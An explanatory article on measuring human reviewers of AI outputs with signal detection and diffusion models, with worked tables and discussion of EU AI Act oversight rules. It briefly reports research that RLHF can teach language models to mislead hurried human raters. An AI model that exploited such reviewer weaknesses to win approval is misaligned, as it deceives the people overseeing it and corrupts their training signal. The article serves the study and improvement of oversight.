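# Modeling time-pressured human oversight with signal detection and diffusion models

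## What a reviewer's verdict on an AI output measures

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, people check what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong. The person checking, called the reviewer, usually has limited time for each item and ends with a verdict, either approving the output or flagging it as wrong. Reviewers are usually scored by the share of their verdicts that turn out correct. Two models from experimental psychology, signal detection theory and the diffusion model, get more information from the same verdicts by estimating how well the reviewer tells good outputs from bad ones, how readily the reviewer objects, and how much evidence the reviewer gathers before deciding.

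Suppose a reviewer has three minutes to decide whether an AI system has correctly answered a question about a text of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read the text once. The AI gives an answer and a paragraph of argument for it. The reviewer skims the text, finds a passage that seems to fit, and approves the answer, which is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave paid reviewers nearly this task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

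There are at least three ways to end up with that wrong approval.

The reviewer may have been unable to tell that the answer was wrong. She found the right paragraph and weighed the argument against it, but the wrong answer looked as good to her as a right one would have. This is a problem of sensitivity, and it calls for something that makes bad answers look different from good ones, such as a better search tool, links from each claim to its source, or training. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, ask whether such cues reach the person, whether the person notices them, and whether the person reads them correctly.

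Or she may have leaned toward approving. She saw that a quotation did not quite fit and let it pass, perhaps because flagging it meant writing a justification, or because the last forty answers were fine. Better tools would do little for her, since she already had the evidence and wanted more than she should have before objecting. The fix is to change what she gains or loses by objecting. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, which directly encourages this lean toward approval.

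The reviewer may instead have stopped looking too early, before she reached the sentence two pages further on that contradicts the answer. If the time limit cut her off, a longer one helps. If she chose to stop after fifty seconds, a longer limit changes nothing unless she also has a reason to use it.

The causes can occur together, and treating the wrong one can do harm. If a reviewer cannot tell good outputs from bad ones at all, urging her to be more suspicious will make her flag more of both, at the same rate.

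### Four outcomes and one score

Scoring a verdict requires ground truth, an independent answer to compare it with. For the three-minute task, ground truth came from three to five people who answered the same question with no time limit. The signal the reviewer is trying to detect is an error in the output, and her verdict has four possible outcomes. Flagging a bad output is a hit, and approving one is a miss. Flagging a good output is a false alarm, and approving one is a correct approval, which textbooks call a "correct rejection" because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is present. Some studies use the opposite coding. For example, Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong answer that a person accepts, which is a miss here.

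The scheme also applies to other kinds of checking. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses it for job candidates who correct AI-assisted work, counting a corrected error as a hit and a change to a true statement as a false alarm. The paper also counts a false alarm when someone refuses or cancels work that breaks no written rule.

Percent correct uses only the sum of hits and correct approvals. Each invented reviewer below checks 50 bad outputs and 50 good ones. The last column assumes the reviewers behave the same way when only 5 outputs in 100 are bad.

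| Reviewer | Bad outputs flagged, of 50 | Good outputs flagged, of 50 | Percent correct | Percent correct when 5 in 100 are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 70 | 79 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 70 | 61 |
| C | 23 | 3 | 70 | 92 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 95 |

A, B and C each get 70 right out of 100. A and B are equally good at telling good outputs from bad, but A leans toward approving and B leans just as far toward objecting. C misses more than half of the bad outputs, but on the standard calculation she tells good from bad better than A or B. With the same ability and no lean toward approving, she would get about 77 right. Her problem is that she wants a great deal of evidence before she objects, and training her to spot errors would not address that.

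The last column shows the effect of prevalence, the share of reviewed outputs that are bad. The reviewers are the same, but their scores now range from 61 to 92, and someone who approved everything without reading would score higher than all of them. Real reviewers may well change their habits when errors become rare, which makes matters worse. The column also shows why a lean isn't always a fault, because when bad outputs are rare and false alarms do a lot of harm, a sensible reviewer should require a fair amount of evidence before flagging. Whether C requires too much evidence depends on how much harm a miss does.

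Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found something close to this pattern in an experiment where 290 people looked at sets of sixteen words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, some could explore the evidence with AI help but saw no recommendation, and a control group worked alone. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity, but people who saw a recommendation declared a theme present on less evidence than the control group. Their threshold was lower by between 0.19 and 0.34 standard deviations, depending on the design, while the threshold of people who explored without a recommendation stayed close to the control group's. Participants who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge made no difference to their threshold.

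The signal in this experiment was a theme, so the shift in threshold describes how people judged the word puzzle and is only indirect evidence of how they would check an AI's answer. Each person also completed only twenty trials, so the lack of a difference in sensitivity is weaker evidence than the difference in threshold. Still, someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the choice of interface did not matter.

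The same problem arises when the reviewer is a language model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models that audit recommendations, points out that a model's accuracy can change because it has become better at telling good recommendations from bad ones or because it has become more suspicious, and that a designer should respond to these changes in opposite ways.

### What the clock adds

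A reviewer's hits and false alarms are enough to show whether mistakes come from an inability to tell good outputs from bad or from a bias toward one verdict, but not whether the reviewer stopped too early. Two reviewers could both have A's exact counts even though one spends forty seconds on each item and the other spends the full three minutes. The slower one may be near the limit of what she can see, while the faster one may be able to do much better with more time.

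The important measure is the speed-accuracy trade-off, the accuracy a reviewer gains by taking longer or loses by hurrying. If her accuracy is still rising when she gives her verdict, she stopped too early. If it has levelled off, more time will not help, because she is limited by what she can detect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured a roughly similar curve for an AI reviewer, using lookups instead of minutes. The reviewer checked drafts of company financial figures that contained planted errors, with 25 defective drafts for each budget of lookups. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. The first lookup added 32 percentage points and each later one added about 8 or 9 on average, because the reviewer was fairly good at guessing where to look: it landed on the defective line about twice as often as a random lookup would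 have. A person working under time pressure may not follow the same curve.

Mapping such a curve for people is expensive because it means testing them at several time limits. The diffusion model can instead be used to estimate a reviewer's caution from their verdicts and response times. It treats a verdict as the end of a process in which evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary, and caution is the distance between the boundaries. Response times alone are not a good measure of caution because they can include time spent on other tasks. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who saw only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average and people who explored without one took 48.5, but some of the roughly twenty extra seconds presumably went on using the exploration tools rather than weighing evidence.

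Engineers developed signal detection theory for radar, where an operator must decide whether a blip is an aircraft or noise. By the mid-1950s psychologists had brought it into psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, because the field's older methods did not separate what people could perceive from what they were willing to report. Roger Ratcliff introduced the diffusion model to psychology in his 1978 work on memory, in which people decided whether they had seen an item before and he modelled both their answers and the time they took.

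### Detecting an error and acting on it

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) make the case for applying signal detection theory to AI oversight. They argue that oversight can reliably reduce risk, as laws and ethical guidelines call for, only if people reliably detect errors, including unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. The theory applies to inaccuracy without much adjustment, but applying it to unfairness requires choosing a standard first, because without one there is no ground truth to make a flag a hit or a false alarm. Langer et al. also group the influences on detection into those from the task, the system and the person, any of which may affect sensitivity or response bias.

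Detection is only the first part of oversight, which Gaube and colleagues describe as a loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, and intervenes. In their hospital example, an AI tool reads head scans for bleeding. A radiologist notices that a finding is false, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it, and changes the report. In their account of the monitoring stage, people accumulate evidence from cues until they have enough to warrant intervening. This is close to a verbal description of the diffusion model, though they do not fit one to data.

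A correct flag achieves nothing if the rest of the oversight process fails. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer with a perfect hit rate still lacks power if the stop button does not work. Verdicts mainly reflect knowledge, but a reviewer whose attention drifts during a dull shift will also miss errors she could have caught, and the paper treats this drift as a failure of self-control.

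The two halves also affect each other. Gaube and colleagues list the perceived burden of intervening among the factors that shape how people interpret what they see. So if an override takes twenty minutes of paperwork, the data may show a lean toward approval as a result, which would be corrected by shortening the form.

### Where the verdicts go

Developers use verdicts like these to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to imitate the ratings, and the developer then tunes the original model to score well with the reward model. A miss therefore enters training as a reward for a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues (2024) called RLHF the most popular method of its kind and stressed that a hurried person's approval can differ from the correctness a developer wants.

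A rater can miss a bad answer because she approves too readily or because she cannot tell it from a good one, and the cause affects what a reward model can learn from her ratings. A rater who approves too readily may still approve good answers more often than bad ones, and the reward model can learn from that difference. Ratings from someone who cannot tell the two apart contain no such difference, and if a certain style of wrong answer looks better to her than the right one, her ratings push the model toward that style.

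The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee such systems while they are in use. Among other things, overseers must be able to detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), override an output and stop the system. The article doesn't specify a required hit rate or a minimum time per case.

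These oversight duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the high-risk obligations. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated on 21 October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products under Annex I. Most of the technical standards meant to specify the high-risk requirements were still being developed in October 2026.

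That leaves the word "effectively" without an agreed test. Guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the EU's own privacy watchdog, takes effective oversight to mean involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking compliance. An auditor with a checklist can cheaply confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has had training. An experiment can measure whether overseers catch bad outputs and correctly override them, but it takes money and expertise, and its results may not carry over to another workplace. For something like fairness, the experimenters may also have no clear ground truth to score against.

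## Computing sensitivity and response bias

Reviewers A and B each judged 70 of 100 outputs correctly, but A leans toward approving and B toward objecting. Separating a reviewer's ability from her response bias requires only counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct approvals. Getting meaningful counts is harder, because someone has to decide beforehand what an error is and how to tell whether an output contains one.

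### Setting up the count

The signal is a bad output, so the analyst needs to define "bad" and decide whether the reviewer gives one verdict on a whole draft or one on each statement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* scores each statement separately, which yields more data per document. But verdicts on the same document tend to be right or wrong together, so forty statements from one draft carry less information than one statement from each of forty drafts.

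Ground truth can come from people who had more time, as it did for the three-minute reading task, or from planting errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution* describes a test in which code inserts errors into the AI's draft after the model has written it. The designers had tried instructing the model to state a falsehood, but it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the attempt to plant an error. Their planted errors follow types that earlier studies found common in machine-written summaries, such as claims the source does not support. Planting establishes ground truth only for the planted errors. The AI may have made other mistakes in the draft, and if a reviewer catches one, it will be counted as a false alarm unless somebody has checked the rest of the draft.

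The test set also needs good outputs. Someone who flags everything has a perfect hit rate, so a test that scores only hits rewards people for flagging too much. The same paper recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors.

Under a time limit, some items end without a verdict, and the analyst has to decide how to treat them. *Visual perceptual learning is effective in the illusory far*, a vision experiment, recorded a missing key press as "target absent". The equivalent here is to count a timeout as an approval. Suppose B runs out of time on one item in five and would have judged those items like the others. Counting them as approvals cuts her hit rate from 0.80 to 0.64 and her false-alarm rate from 0.40 to 0.32. On the measures below, she would seem to have lost a quarter of her ability and all of her suspicion, although her judgment hasn't changed. It is safer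 to report timeouts separately.

### The calculation

The hit rate H is the share of bad outputs the reviewer flagged. The false-alarm rate F is the share of good outputs she flagged. H and F also determine the other two rates, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the rate of correct approvals is 1 − F.

Signal detection theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of error. This amount follows one bell curve for good outputs and another, centred higher, for bad ones. In the simplest version, the two curves have the same spread. The reviewer flags an output when the evidence exceeds her criterion. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the centres, in the same units.

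The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If a reviewer flags 16% of good outputs, her criterion must sit one standard deviation above the centre of the good curve. In general it sits −z(F) above the good centre and z(H) below the bad one. Adding the two distances gives

d' = z(H) − z(F),

and measuring the criterion from the halfway point gives

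c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)].

Reviewer A flagged 30 of 50 bad outputs and 10 of 50 good ones, so H is 0.60 and F is 0.20. Their z values are 0.25 and −0.84. Her d' is 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09, and her c is −0.5 × (0.25 − 0.84), or about 0.29.

| Reviewer | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.84 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.84 | −0.25 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
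| C | 0.46 | 0.06 | −0.10 | −1.55 | 1.45 | 0.83 |

A and B have the same d', and their criteria lie equally far from the midpoint on opposite sides. A, B and C all have the same accuracy. When good and bad outputs are equally common, the proportion correct is 0.5 + (H − F)/2, according to a University of Birmingham handout, and H − F is 0.40 for all three. C's d' is higher because a false-alarm rate of 0.06 is hard to achieve. On the z scale, the distance from 0.10 to 0.06 is more than twice the distance from 0.44 to 0.40.

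Neither d' nor c is enough on its own to judge a reviewer. The best c depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of reviewer mistake is, and a d' measured under a time limit partly reflects how much evidence the reviewer chose to gather.

If a study counts good outputs rather than errors as the signal, d' stays the same and c changes sign. The terms used for c can be confusing for the same reason. Textbooks call a low criterion "liberal" or "lenient" because the observer readily reports a signal. *Measuring the Human Contribution* describes over-reliance on AI as a "too lenient" criterion, meaning lenient toward the AI's work. When errors are the signal, this corresponds to a high c.

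The estimates are also uncertain. With 50 good and 50 bad outputs, the standard error of A's d' is about 0.27, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.6 to 1.6. If only 5 of her 100 outputs were bad, the standard error would be about 0.59, because her hit rate would be estimated from five items. The standard error of c is always half that of d', so the same data give a more precise estimate of a reviewer's bias than of her sensitivity.

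### Rates of 0 and 1

A reviewer who catches all ten bad outputs in a test has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. Hit rates of 1 occur often when a test contains few bad outputs. The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to each of the four counts, which makes the hit rate (hits + 0.5)/(bad outputs + 1). *Measuring the Human Contribution* adopts this correction and advises estimating d' across several tasks. Another rule replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items. *Visual perceptual learning* replaced rates of 0 with 0.01 and rates of 1 with 0.99.

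The choice of correction can change d' substantially. For a reviewer with ten hits out of ten and one false alarm out of ten, d' is 2.79 with the log-linear correction, 2.93 with the 1/(2N) rule and 3.61 with the fixed values. The fixed values are hard to defend because they treat ten out of ten the same as a thousand out of a thousand. The log-linear correction tends to underestimate d', especially in short tests, so a comparison between reviewers or time limits is only fair if each had about the same number of items. The analyst should apply the log-linear correction to every reviewer, including those whose rates aren't extreme.

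### Combining reviewers

Analysts with small samples may be tempted to pool everyone's verdicts into one table. Pooling A and B gives H = 0.70 and F = 0.30, so d' is 1.05 and c is 0. This c describes neither woman's response bias. The loss in d' is small here, but it grows when reviewers' criteria are more extreme. Two people who each have a d' of 2, with criteria one standard deviation on either side of the midpoint, have a pooled d' of only 1.28. A study could therefore report that a time limit reduced sensitivity when the limit had only made reviewers' criteria more varied.

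Computing d' for each person and averaging avoids this, but each person's estimate may rest on very few items. A mixed probit model (also called multilevel or hierarchical) is a compromise. It sets the probability of a flag to Φ(b₀ + b₁x), where Φ is the inverse of z and x is 1 for a bad output and 0 for a good one. The slope b₁ is d' and the intercept b₀ is z(F). Each reviewer has their own slope and intercept, and the model estimates these values together with how they vary across reviewers. It pulls the estimates for people with little data toward the group average. Outputs can also have their own terms, since some errors are harder to spot than others.

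*Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argued for multilevel models over separate calculations for each person and supplied code for both. A hearing study, *Behavioral effects of rhythm, carrier frequency and temporal cueing*, estimated d' and the effects of its conditions in a single model. The two-step alternative, computing a d' for each condition and then analyzing those values, would normally treat a d' from ten trials as being as precise as one from five hundred.

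Papers that use such a model define c in different ways, so readers have to check which definition applies. *The effects of communicating illness diagnostic and treatment information*, a study of when people expect antibiotics, defines c as −b₀, the distance of the criterion from the centre of the noise curve. *Bodily action penetrates affective perception*, a study of judgments of facial expressions, uses −(2b₀ + b₁)/2, the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the noise and signal curves. Reviewer A's c is 0.84 by the first definition and 0.29 by the second. Coding x as −½ for good outputs and +½ for bad ones avoids the conversion, because the intercept is then −c by the second definition.

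### Confidence ratings and unequal spread

Confidence ratings let an analyst see what a reviewer would have done at several criteria, rather than only the one she used for her yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a reviewer rates 100 bad and 100 good outputs as "surely bad", "probably bad", "probably good" or "surely good". The analyst gets three criteria by first counting only "surely bad" as a flag, then adding "probably bad", then "probably good".

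| Ratings counted as a flag | Bad outputs flagged, of 100 | Good outputs flagged, of 100 | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surely bad | 50 | 7 | 1.48 |
| Probably bad or surer | 69 | 23 | 1.23 |
| Anything short of surely good | 84 | 50 | 0.99 |

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each row gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The hypothetical reviewer's ability is the same throughout, yet her d' falls by a third as the criterion loosens. This happens because the formula assumes that her evidence is equally spread for good and bad outputs, when it actually varies about one and a half times as much for the bad ones. Unequal spread could easily occur in AI review, where some errors are obvious and others are hard to find.

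An analyst can check both assumptions by plotting z(H) against z(F). According to Szalma and Hancock, in *A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis*, a straight line supports the assumption of bell curves, a slope of 1 supports equal spread, and using d' is inadvisable if the slope differs from 1. Here the slope is about 0.67. Alternatives include the area under the curve, which is about 0.80, and dₐ, which is the distance between the centres divided by an average of the two spreads. dₐ is about 1.17 whichever criterion the reviewer uses. Without ratings, an analyst can't tell whether an instruction to be more suspicious has lowered d' or only moved the reviewer along a curve like this one.

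The mixed probit model extends to ratings. In *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia*, 200 participants rated words, some of which contained errors, as certainly correct, rather certain or uncertain. The model had one slope for d' and an intercept for each of the two boundaries between ratings. If students with and without dyslexia used different criteria, their intercepts would differ, and if one group was better at telling errors from correct spellings, the slope would differ. An oversight experiment could use the same analysis with time limit in place of dyslexia.

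### Side-by-side comparison

Reviewers sometimes see two outputs and choose the better one. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives formulas for this task, as well as for verdicts and ratings. If exactly one of the two outputs is bad, the reviewer compares the evidence against each and needs no criterion for flagging. She may still favour whichever output comes first, so the experimenter should vary the order.

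Comparing two outputs is also easier than judging one alone. An unbiased reviewer gets Φ(d'/2) of single verdicts right and Φ(d'/√2) of comparisons. That is 69% and 76% for a d' of 1, and 84% and 92% for a d' of 2. *Can we trust the judge?*, a forum proposal for scoring people who judge debates between AI systems, equates a d' of 1 with about 75% correct and a d' of 2 with about 84%. The 75% fits comparisons but the 84% fits single verdicts, so using both as benchmarks would understate how much better a judge with a d' of 2 is than one with a d' of 1.

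The share of comparisons an unbiased reviewer gets right equals the area under her ROC curve, so comparisons are a good way to measure sensitivity when criteria vary a lot. But they don't measure how readily she would object to a single output, and they don't identify cases where both outputs are bad and she should have rejected the pair.

### What Benk and Miller measured

Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment is one of the few to report d' and c for people working with AI advice. They randomly assigned 290 UK participants to five conditions. One group was a control, and another explored without a recommendation. The other three saw a yes-or-no recommendation, either alone, with an explanation and uncertainty cues, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The advice came from GPT-4 outputs prepared in advance and was 70% accurate. The word sets included misleading cues. Each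 participant judged ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

Recommendations shifted the criterion, c, without a significant difference in d' or accuracy. Relative to the control group, c was lower by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, 0.34 with an added explanation and 0.21 with added exploration tools, each with a standard error of 0.06. With exploration alone it was lower by 0.09, which could be chance. People who saw a recommendation, alone or with an explanation, also lowered their criterion between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, while the control and exploration-only groups did not. Sensitivity rose in every group, most among those who explored without a recommendation.

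Benk and Miller suggest that a recommendation discourages the effort people need to improve their own judgment. The larger gain in the exploration-only group is consistent with this. But feedback stopped when the second phase began, so the changes over time combine the effects of practice and the loss of feedback.

Because the signal was a theme, the lower c means that people found more of the real themes and accepted more false ones. Benk and Miller have a forensic analyst in mind, for whom the extra false alarms would be false accusations. For a person overseeing the AI, the signal would be a wrong recommendation, so the lower c doesn't directly show that people approved the AI's advice more readily. If the AI had recommended "present" every time, converting c to that coding would only change its sign, and the lower c would mean a lean toward approval. But when the AI recommends "absent",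 deferring to it means declaring fewer themes, which raises c.

People using automated aids seem to do something like this. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) suggests that operators shift their criterion on each trial toward the aid's diagnosis, though by less than would be optimal. Someone using an aid then has one criterion after "present" and another after "absent", and a single c blends the two in proportions that depend on how often the aid gave each answer. Splitting the trials by recommendation would separate the two criteria. Rescoring the trials with wrong recommendations as the signal would measure how well the person detects the aid's errors, which is what matters for oversight.

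Ten puzzles per phase are too few to estimate an individual's d' and c reliably. If half contained the theme, a person's hit rate could take only six values. For someone with A's true rates, the standard error would be about 0.85 for d' and 0.43 for c, so her measured d' could easily be below zero or above 2.5. The choice of correction for rates of 0 or 1 would also have a large effect. A person who answered "absent" every time would have a c of 1.38 under the log-linear rule and 2.33 if the rates were replaced with 0.01. Benk and Miller do not report which correction they used.

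Group averages are much more precise because most of the individual noise cancels across the roughly 58 people in each condition. A rough calculation from the figures above gives a standard error of about 0.06 for a difference in c, close to what Benk and Miller report, and about 0.11 for a difference in d'. The experiment could therefore detect a shift of 0.19 in the criterion but quite easily miss a change of the same size in sensitivity.

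### What moves sensitivity and bias

Gaube and colleagues give many specific examples of the task, system and person factors that Langer and colleagues describe in their 2024 paper on signal detection. Errors are harder to notice when people have too little time with the material, a cue arrives late, or an interface scatters information across several screens, so these conditions should mostly reduce d'. Training people to look at the relevant cues should raise it. Prior beliefs, the perceived consequences of errors and the burden of intervening seem more likely to change c.

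The sorting is only a starting point for an experiment. In Benk and Miller's data, the group that saw explanations of the AI's answers had the largest shift in criterion and no detectable advantage in sensitivity, even though explanations might be expected to help people discriminate.

Unfair outputs are harder to fit into this scheme. A reviewer can sometimes see unfairness in a single case, such as when a rejection letter cites an applicant's age, but unequal treatment of groups may be visible only across many cases. Gaube and colleagues, citing the 2024 paper, assign this kind of unfairness to oversight that works on aggregate data over days or weeks.

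Suppose a hiring system selects 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women, where a fair system would select 25% of each. Every individual rejection could look reasonable. A reviewer who saw the results for 10 men and 10 women and compared the selection rates perfectly would have a d' of only about 0.5 for telling this system from the fair one. Her d' would be about 1.6 with 100 of each and about 3.3 with 400 of each. More training or time per application could not raise her d' above the limit set by the number of cases she sees. She has to judge batches rather than individual applications, which leaves far fewer verdicts for estimating her sensitivity and response bias.

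Improving oversight may also mean assigning it to someone else. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which requiring physicians to assess a case independently did not improve their oversight. The paper suggests that hospitals and developers with monitoring tools may be better able to find biases at scale than physicians treating patients under time pressure.

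### When the ground truth is disputed

These measures need a correct label for each output, but many AI outputs have no agreed right answer. If 10% of the labels in each category are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the reviewer's mistakes, A's d' drops from 1.09 to 0.86, and a flawless reviewer would score only 2.56. But if the experts who set the ground truth fall for the same persuasive answers as the reviewer, her misses count as correct approvals and her d' overstates her sensitivity.

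More experts or more time can reduce such mistakes, but not disagreement about the standard. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, imagine a provider that sells a system for choosing whom to interview and specifies minimum selection rates for minority groups as its test of unfairness. They ask whether that interpretation binds the employer's overseer. If it doesn't, the ground truth can change when the system passes from provider to user, and it becomes hard to show that the AI has unduly swayed her. Langer and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on compliance testing, note that the various definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. When standards differ, the analyst can at least score the same verdicts against each one and report a separate d' for each. A reviewer with a d' near zero on one standard and 1.5 on another may be applying the second competently.

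Other outputs are bad to a degree, such as a summary that is accurate but leaves out a caveat. Fuzzy signal detection theory, which Szalma and Hancock tested, replaces the yes-or-no label with a number s between 0 (entirely good, in this setting) and 1 (entirely bad). The reviewer's response is also a number, r, on the same scale. Each item then counts partly toward several outcomes:

- hit = the smaller of s and r
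- miss = s − r, or 0 if that is negative
- false alarm = r − s, or 0 if that is negative
- correct approval = the smaller of 1 − s and 1 − r

If s is 0.67 and the reviewer responds with 0.33, the item counts as one third hit, one third miss and one third correct approval. H is the sum of the hits divided by the sum of s, and F is the sum of the false alarms divided by the sum of 1 − s. In Szalma and Hancock's example of five trials from one participant, H is 1.83/2.83, or 0.65, and F is 0.33/2.17, or 0.15. The ordinary formulas then give a d' of about 1.4 and a c of about 0.3.

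The ordinary formulas assume two normal distributions with equal variance, and fuzzy rates are not guaranteed to meet that assumption. Szalma and Hancock tested this with ROC curves and found that the assumptions held. They also found that fuzzy scoring gave higher sensitivity than traditional scoring when items were ambiguous. Partial credit alone could produce some of that increase, so a fuzzy d' should not be compared directly with an ordinary one.

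The results depend on the rule that assigns s, which Szalma and Hancock call the most crucial step. In air traffic control, the rule can use the measured distance between aircraft. A conflict is traditionally defined as a separation of five nautical miles or less, and a fuzzy rule can treat six miles as nearly a conflict instead of as no conflict. For AI outputs, a natural choice would be the share of experts who call the output bad. That works if the experts disagree because the output is middling. But if they disagree because half apply one standard and half another, an output can get an s of 0.5 even though every expert considers it either fine or plainly wrong. A reviewer who rates it 0.5 then gets full credit for a judgment that no expert made.

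## Estimating caution from response times

When d' is low under a time limit, response times can help show whether the reviewer stopped too early or couldn't tell good outputs from bad. A reviewer who stops early responds quickly, while one who can barely tell them apart usually responds slowly. The diffusion model uses this difference to estimate caution and drift rate separately.

### How the process runs

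A reviewer opens an AI's answer, spends a few seconds on an initial reading, weighs the evidence, and clicks to record her verdict. The initial reading and the click are non-decision time. The diffusion model represents the weighing as a point moving between two boundaries, one for flagging the answer and one for approving it. A quotation that doesn't match its source moves the point toward "flag", and a figure that checks out moves it toward "approve". When the point reaches a boundary, she gives that verdict. Her response time is the decision time plus the non-decision time.

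The movement has a steady part, the drift rate v, and a random part. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) attributes the randomness to noisy input, variable firing of neurons and momentary lapses of attention. This randomness explains why the same person can give different verdicts on the same item. A computer can simulate one verdict by adding 0.1v plus a random number to the evidence for each tenth of a second until the total crosses a boundary.

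With the noise setting s at 1, and ignoring the boundaries, the evidence after t seconds has moved by vt on average, with a standard deviation of √t. If the drift v is 0.2, the average movement after one second is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the evidence is nearly useless. After 25 seconds, both are 5. Because the average movement grows faster than the standard deviation, a larger distance between the boundaries, a, makes verdicts slower and more accurate.

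Analysts cannot estimate s, v and a together from verdicts and response times, because multiplying all three by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged. They therefore fix s, usually at 0.1 or 1, according to *Cognitive Models in Intelligence Research* (Frischkorn and Schubert, 2018). For the same behavior, a study that sets s to 0.1 will report values of v and a that are a tenth as large as those from a study that sets it to 1.

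Experiments broadly support the psychological names for the parameters. In the studies that Myers and colleagues collect, instructions to avoid mistakes increased boundary separation and time pressure reduced it. Harder stimuli and 24 hours without sleep both lowered the drift rate. The starting point moved toward a response when it was more common or better rewarded. Requiring several key presses per response lengthened non-decision time. But Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, note that a manipulation rarely affects only one parameter. An analyst studying time limits should therefore allow for changes in drift rate and non-decision time as well as caution.

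### The same accuracy from different causes

For a reviewer who starts midway between the boundaries, with s = 1, the model gives

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−av))

mean decision time = (a/2v) tanh(av/2).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 toward 1 as av grows. The table applies these formulas to an invented reviewer, first at her normal pace, then with half the caution, then with half the drift rate.

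| | v | a | Percent correct | Mean decision time | Standard deviation of decision time | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.2 | 10 | 88.1 | 19.0 s | 14.6 s | 2.36 |
| Half the caution | 0.2 | 5 | 73.1 | 5.8 s | 4.6 s | 1.23 |
| Half the drift rate | 0.1 | 10 | 73.1 | 23.1 s | 18.6 s | 1.23 |

Accuracy depends only on the product av, so halving either factor lowers the reviewer's accuracy by the same 15 percentage points and her d' from about 2.36 to 1.23. An analyst with only the counts would report lost sensitivity, even if the reviewer still extracts information from each output as quickly as before but now decides after gathering less of it.

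The decision times are very different, because less caution makes her faster and a lower drift rate makes her slower. If she halved her caution, she can return to 88.1% by taking the 19 seconds she used to take. If her drift rate halved, she would have to double her caution to 20 to return to 88.1%, and her decisions would then take 76 seconds on average. Better tools or clearer outputs would probably help her more than an extra minute per decision.

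Psychologists have had a similar argument about people who must watch for a rare event while doing other work. Strickland and colleagues describe experiments in which participants sort letter strings into words and non-words, and must also press a special key if, for example, a word names an animal. The extra duty slows people down even on ordinary words. A leading explanation was that watching for the rare event takes mental capacity away from the main task. A higher threshold for the ordinary responses can also cause the slowing, by giving people more time to notice the special event. Researchers who fitted models of this type (here with the possible responses racing each other) found a loss of capacity only in some tasks, usually very demanding ones such as simulated air traffic control.

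### Two ways to lean toward approval

A reviewer may start closer to the "approve" boundary, perhaps because the last forty outputs were fine, so that approving takes less evidence than flagging. Or she may start midway but interpret what she reads in the AI's favor, which adds a constant push toward approval to her drift. *Assessing underlying processes of implicit weight bias* (2026) calls the shifted start "response bias" and the altered drift "stimulus bias". In signal detection theory, the term "response bias", measured by c, covers both.

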